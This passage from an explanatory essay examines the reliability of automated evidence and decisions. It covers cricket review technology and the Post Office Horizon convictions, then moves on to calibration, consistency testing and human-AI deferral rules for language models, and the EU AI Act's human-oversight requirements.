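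Gaffaney could see the mismatch and had the authority to act on it, but it could mean either that the noise was not an edge or that the equipment was out of sync. Michael Atherton, the former England captain, thought the third umpire gave the only decision he could, since he had to be certain before overturning Raza's call. Under this standard of review, the original call stands whether the evidence is faulty or weak.

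A better procedure would have been to ask the operator to check the microphone before drawing any conclusion about Carey, because there was a clear noise as the ball passed the bat but the spike appeared far from that moment. Confidence in the equipment was already low. In the first Test, officials had defended an out decision based on a slightly mistimed spike by saying that sound and picture could be two frames apart.

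CricTracker's *England review reinstated after Snicko error in Carey decision* reports that England's coach and team manager took the matter to the match referee that evening. The team got its review back before play the next morning, but the 34 runs Carey had added still counted.

### When a court presumes that the computer worked

In all three sports cases, somebody had seen or heard the ball, but a person accused on the basis of computer records may have no comparable evidence with which to challenge them.

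Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, partly because most computer errors are either obvious or caused by people entering wrong data. Parliament abolished it, and courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

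The presumption is convenient for a breath-testing instrument with a known design and regular checks. It proved disastrous with Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

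Sub-postmasters could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

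The presumption was therefore only part of the cause. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and a stricter rule would have achieved little if a witness could satisfy it by assuring the court that Horizon was sound. But the presumption meant that the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon's reliability at the outset, and that defendants needed evidence they could not get.

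A good general record would not have been enough to answer the question either. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. That is 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 24, a third of the shortfalls are false, even though the software handles 99.99% of accounts correctly. The share is this high because investigators look only at shortfalls, just as players mostly challenge calls that look wrong.

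The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, and suggested excluding items such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any new rule. The call closed that April with the presumption still in place.

A workable reform would require the party relying on a complex system to disclose the system's known faults, error logs and access records before the defence has to show that anything went wrong. Defendants cannot point to a bug they don't know exists, and disclosure would take little work if the system is well maintained.

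### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts already test expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by submitting a program's output without an expert.

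Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without a witness would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if they would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as an electronic scale. For a disputed DNA mixture, the party offering the result would have to show that the program was reliable in general and that it had worked reliably on this sample, which is the requirement that concerns faults.

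Rule 707 might not have covered Horizon's output. A statement that a branch is £5,000 short looks like ordinary bookkeeping rather than expert opinion, so a judge could decide that Rule 702, and therefore Rule 707, did not apply. Some critics also fear that Rule 707 would encourage parties to submit machine output without an expert the other side could question.

Public comment on proposed Rule 707 closed on 16 February 2026. A new evidence rule needs approval from the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, and then from the Supreme Court, which must send it to Congress by 1 May of the year it takes effect. Rule 707 is therefore not in force at the end of 2026 and could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

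### What to record for a contested ruling

Whichever side has to prove reliability, it can do so only if somebody kept the evidence. For a disputed pitch, the file would need at least the following:

| Record | What it should contain | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Camera images with times, and the batter's height | Whether a fresh calculation gives the same result |
| Software version | The version and settings in use for that pitch | Whether earlier accuracy tests apply |
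| Calibration checks | The last check before the pitch and the first one after | Whether a camera had moved |
| Original call | The umpire's ball or strike, saved before the ABS result | Whether the review changed anything |
| Reason for any change | The measurement, fault or human decision behind it, with a name and time | Who decided, and on what evidence |

The last row should also cover decisions to leave a call unchanged. In the Soderstrom case nothing changed, and the useful record would be the message the controller sent to Beck, alongside the track.

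Raw data let a supplier correct its own work. In 2010, Hawkins publicly criticised a cricket track by the rival company Virtual Eye. Virtual Eye's *Response to Hawkins Open Letter* (2010) says its operations manager had already logged the ball as an "operator error" that did not affect the result. The graphic had read "Decision Stands" when it should have referred to the umpire's decision. The company regenerated the track and published the corrected version next to the original.

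BBG Sports had weaker evidence for its account of the Carey error. Because Carey admitted hitting the ball, it inferred that the operator "must have selected" the wrong microphone. A log of the selected microphone would have settled the matter without his admission, and the fault might have gone undiscovered if he had not admitted the hit.

The people a ruling affects also need access to the file. Collins writes in The Conversation that the ITF and the ICC refused to release details of their tests of tracking systems, and that he was always told the information was commercially sensitive. Such secrecy may be tolerable in sport. Fujitsu kept a log of known Horizon errors, but defendants could not use it because they did not know it existed.

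Records also have to be kept for as long as a ruling has consequences. A league might safely delete its camera images after a season or two, but the records behind a criminal conviction can be needed for much longer. Tracy Felstead, a Post Office counter clerk convicted on Horizon evidence in 2002, did not clear her name until 2021.

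## Applying the procedure to AI systems that judge rather than measure

Investigators could in principle have checked a Horizon shortfall by going through the branch's transactions one by one. When a program flags an insurance claim as fraudulent, investigators have no sum to recalculate. The program uses the claim's amounts, dates and wording to assign a label, which is either right or wrong rather than off by a measurable amount. The same is true of a diagnosis suggested by software or a verdict from a language model, an AI system that answers questions in ordinary text.

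No manufacturer can give a standard deviation for an AI system's judgement, but an organisation can still set a margin using the same comparison. It needs to know how often the system is wrong on cases like the one in dispute, and how often a person would be.

### Testing on local cases

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to decide which claims are fraudulent. The insurer can take 1,000 closed claims, hide the outcomes, and compare the model's answers with what investigators found. The claims should be newer than the model's training data, because the model may have memorised the outcome of an old public case. For its October 2026 rankings, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, removed publicly available questions from its test of factual knowledge.

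Closed claims are an imperfect answer key. Investigators mostly examine claims that somebody already suspects, so undetected fraudulent claims count as honest. The insurer can reduce this problem by having investigators also examine a random sample of claims.

The sample also has to be large enough. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Rare kinds of claim need their own samples, because a good result on car insurance is weak evidence of accuracy on travel insurance.

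A model's ratings can also become inaccurate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 10% of the claims in the test were fraudulent, and of the claims the model rated 70% likely to be fraudulent, 70% were. The insurer then uses the model at a new branch where only 2% of claims are fraudulent. If fraudulent and honest claims otherwise look the same as before, a claim rated 70% has only a 30% chance of being fraudulent there. If the insurer accused every customer whose claim got that rating, most of the accusations would be wrong.

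### Does 90% confidence mean 90%?

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The insurer can check this by grouping its test claims by the model's stated confidence. These figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 100 | 58 | 58% |

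The model is overconfident at every level, but its stated confidence is still useful because the insurer can treat a stated 90% as 80% and a stated 80% as 58%. If the model had been right 89% of the time at all three levels, its stated confidence would not have helped the insurer decide which claims to check.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used this method to get probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false and recorded its probabilities of answering "true" and "false". They calculated a raw score by dividing the probability of "true" by the sum of the two. They then sorted the scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

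Without such a correction, the gap can be very large. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results from May 2026 on a set of very difficult academic questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly, with a calibration error of 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate, at 44%, but better calibrated, with an error of 38%. These questions are much harder than most office work, so the insurer should not apply the figures to its claims.

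### Asking again and changing the wording

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, a 2025 study of English exam questions, found that a model can switch between right and wrong answers when someone rephrases the instructions or reorders the options. It found that human mistakes were more closely tied to what each person had learned.

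*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

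Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Models also fail more often on this exam than on easy tasks in general, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly in four tries. But anyone who plans to use a model thousands of times needs the consistent figure as well as the single-try figure.

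Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An insurer that uses an AI system to judge photographs of damaged cars should therefore test it on photographs and written claims separately.

The insurer can turn inconsistency into a substitute for a margin. Suppose it asks the model about each test claim five times, with different wording and the options in a different order, and takes the majority answer:

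| Votes for the majority answer | Claims | Majority correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| 4 of 5 | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 80 | 44 | 55% |

If the insurer wants at least 90% accuracy before the model decides alone, every claim without a unanimous answer falls inside the margin. People would then review 200 claims, which include 60 of the model's 92 mistakes.

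In the other 32 mistakes, all five answers are the same. Repeating a question, like measuring the scatter of a camera's readings, can't reveal an error that occurs every time. If the model always mistakes a foreign date format for a forged date, it will be wrong all five times. Finding that kind of error requires testing the model on cases with known answers.

### How often models guess

A model can also indicate its own margin of uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The test penalises wrong answers because, without a penalty, models are encouraged to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

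Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026, although the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the model second in factual knowledge. In late October, the firm measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

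Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a hallucination rate of 59%, gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so 29% of its answers are wrong. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives about 2 wrong answers, or 3% of its answers. A user of the second model could have a person decide the questions it declines, but a user of the first would need another way to find the doubtful answers.

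A low rate isn't enough on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate can also change quickly between versions. In September, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, so the later rate of 59% does not show that OpenAI's models had started guessing more.

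### When the machine should pass a case to a person

Deferral means that an AI system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest rule looks only at the machine. Let *m* be the probability that the machine is wrong, *M* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of a human review. If reviewers never made mistakes, the machine should hand over a case when

*m* > *c* / *M*.

If a mistake costs £500 and a review costs £20, the machine should decide only when its chance of error is 4% or less. C. K. Chow worked out the theory of this kind of abstention in 1970 for machines that recognised printed characters.

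Reviewers do make mistakes, however, and may find the same cases difficult. If *h* is the probability that the person is wrong, the machine should hand over the case when

*m* − *h* > *c* / *M*.

This rule requires an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case, which a system can learn from past human decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as earlier work on the problem. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to treat "ask the person" as another possible answer, so it learned to classify cases and to choose which ones to hand over at the same time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites later work by Alves and colleagues on deferring to several experts with limited workloads.

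Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a week and has learned these error rates:

| Type of claim | Claims | Machine wrong | Person wrong | Net saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 2% | 3% | −£25 |
| Illegible receipts | 150 | 20% | 18% | −£10 |
| Unusual treatments | 100 | 16% | 4% | £40 |
| New kinds of policy | 50 | 30% | 10% | £80 |

The machine is bad at reading illegible receipts, but people are almost as bad. Reviewing one prevents a mistake only 2% of the time, so a review saves £10 on average but costs £20. Reviewers do much better on unusual treatments because they can phone the clinic.

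| Who reviews what | Reviews | Mistakes | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides everything | 0 | 75 | £37,500 |
| People review every claim | 1,000 | 57 | £48,500 |
| Review whenever *m* exceeds 4% | 300 | 50 | £31,000 |
| Review whenever *m* − *h* exceeds 4% | 150 | 53 | £29,500 |
| Only 100 reviews, highest *m* first | 100 | 64 | £34,000 |
| Only 100 reviews, highest *m* − *h* first | 100 | 59 | £31,500 |

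With only 100 reviews available, a rule based on the machine's uncertainty uses half of them on illegible receipts. The learned rule uses those 50 on unusual treatments instead and prevents five more mistakes. The table also shows that adding staff to do another 50 reviews a week would save £2,000 after paying for the reviews, but any reviews beyond that would lose money.

The learned rule can go wrong if people behave differently once it is in use. Reviewers who used to see mostly routine claims will now see only difficult ones, and may become more suspicious or more tired. The insurer should therefore measure their accuracy again after the change.

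### Why following the more confident one can fail

It may seem simpler to let the person and the machine both state a probability, then follow whichever is more confident. This can produce worse results than either of them alone. Suppose both assess the same 175 claims:

| Claims | Person's probability of fraud | Machine's probability of fraud | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 90% | 90% | Fraudulent |
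| 15 | 90% | 40% | Honest |
| 15 | 40% | 90% | Honest |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Fraudulent |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Each rates 150 claims at 90%, of which 135 are fraudulent, and 25 claims at 40%, of which 10 are. Each alone would be right on 150 of the 175 claims, or 86%. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so choosing the more confident answer each time gets only 135 right, or 77%.

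*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities can rule out this problem unless it effectively always follows the same party. The theorem allows for the worst possible pattern of disagreement, which may be rare in practice. An insurer can find out whether it is by having both parties assess the same test claims and checking who is right when they disagree. The theorem also does not rule out having one party step in only when the other has made an obvious error.

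### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

Martech Zone, a marketing website, gives the average difference as −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' *g*, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in performance. The site wrongly concludes that combinations did worse than both people alone and AI alone. If a person scores 70%, a machine 80% and the two together 77%, the combination is worse than the machine but better than the person. A hospital unwilling to let the machine decide alone would still gain from using the combination.

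Results also varied widely around the average. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on decision tasks and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. They tended to outperform either one alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

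Comparing a combination of human and AI judgments with the better of their separate results is a demanding test, and slightly unfair in small experiments. Suppose people and AI are both truly 80% accurate, and chance moves each measured result by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The higher of the two results will average about 81%, so a combination that is also 80% accurate will seem about a point worse on average.

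The experiments are also old by AI standards, since the newest date from mid-2023. In most of them, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided, so they provide much less evidence about deferral or about combining answers that people and machines give separately.

Later evidence suggests that separate answers can work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written patient cases. Groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. But a clinic would need several opinions on each patient, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person.

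*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when AI help improves decisions, when it harms them and when full automation is best. One source of harm in the model is correlation neglect, the mistake of counting overlapping evidence twice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also made this mistake.

### Choosing a policy from one curve

There are too many ways of dividing the work for an organisation to test them all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a method that avoids this and needs only one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability *x*.

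If *x* is 90%, the AI alone would be right 90% of the time. If people who see that 90% are right only 85% of the time, the AI should decide without them. In general, the AI should decide when the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* is above *V*(*x*). Otherwise, a person should decide.

To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and could search the internet. When the AI gave 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added information. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. The range between these two values is a margin based on the accuracy of both the AI and the people.

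In a second experiment, new participants made 80,000 judgments under five policies. The table adds the accuracy of GPT-4o alone:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
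| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's probabilities did better than people alone but slightly worse than the AI alone, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found for decisions. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than all three. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest made little difference.

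Of the statements participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that participants gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but gave their own information too much. In the earlier experiment with radiologists, the larger problem was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Training people to trust AI more might therefore help in some workplaces but not in others.

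The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true, because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. Even so, predictions from the first experiment came within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results for all five policies.

Because the curve describes people, an organisation can reuse it when it changes the AI. When probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o's, the best policy still sent a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people. Its estimated accuracy was barely higher than that of the AI alone.

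Specialists may still add something the model lacks. The participants were members of the public checking facts, whereas an insurer's investigator can obtain documents that the model has never seen. The answer key also had errors. When the researchers checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with three labels and could not verify another three. As models improve, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

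### What EU law requires of human oversight

People may want a human to have the final say even when this lowers accuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Makers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

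The article does not require a person to approve every output. It also sets no margin and no minimum accuracy for the overseer. An employer could meet the design requirements and still have a recruiter who accepts every recommendation.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and exams, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, so they now only have to take measures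 to support that understanding.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face from a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

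Requiring two verifiers to confirm a match resembles a screening rule that recalls a woman only if both readers flag her scan. If the verifiers disagree, the person the software identified gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, of which 100 are correct, and each verifier confirms 95% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones. One verifier would confirm 95 correct and 90 false matches, so only 51% of the confirmed matches would be right. Two verifiers whose mistakes are independent would both confirm about 90 correct and 9 false matches, so 91% would be right.

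But a face that fools one verifier may well fool the other. If the second verifier accepts half of the false matches that the first accepted, 45 remain and the share falls to 67%. An agency can measure this overlap by adding known false matches to the verifiers' normal work and counting how often both accept the same one. It should also hide each verifier's answer from the other.
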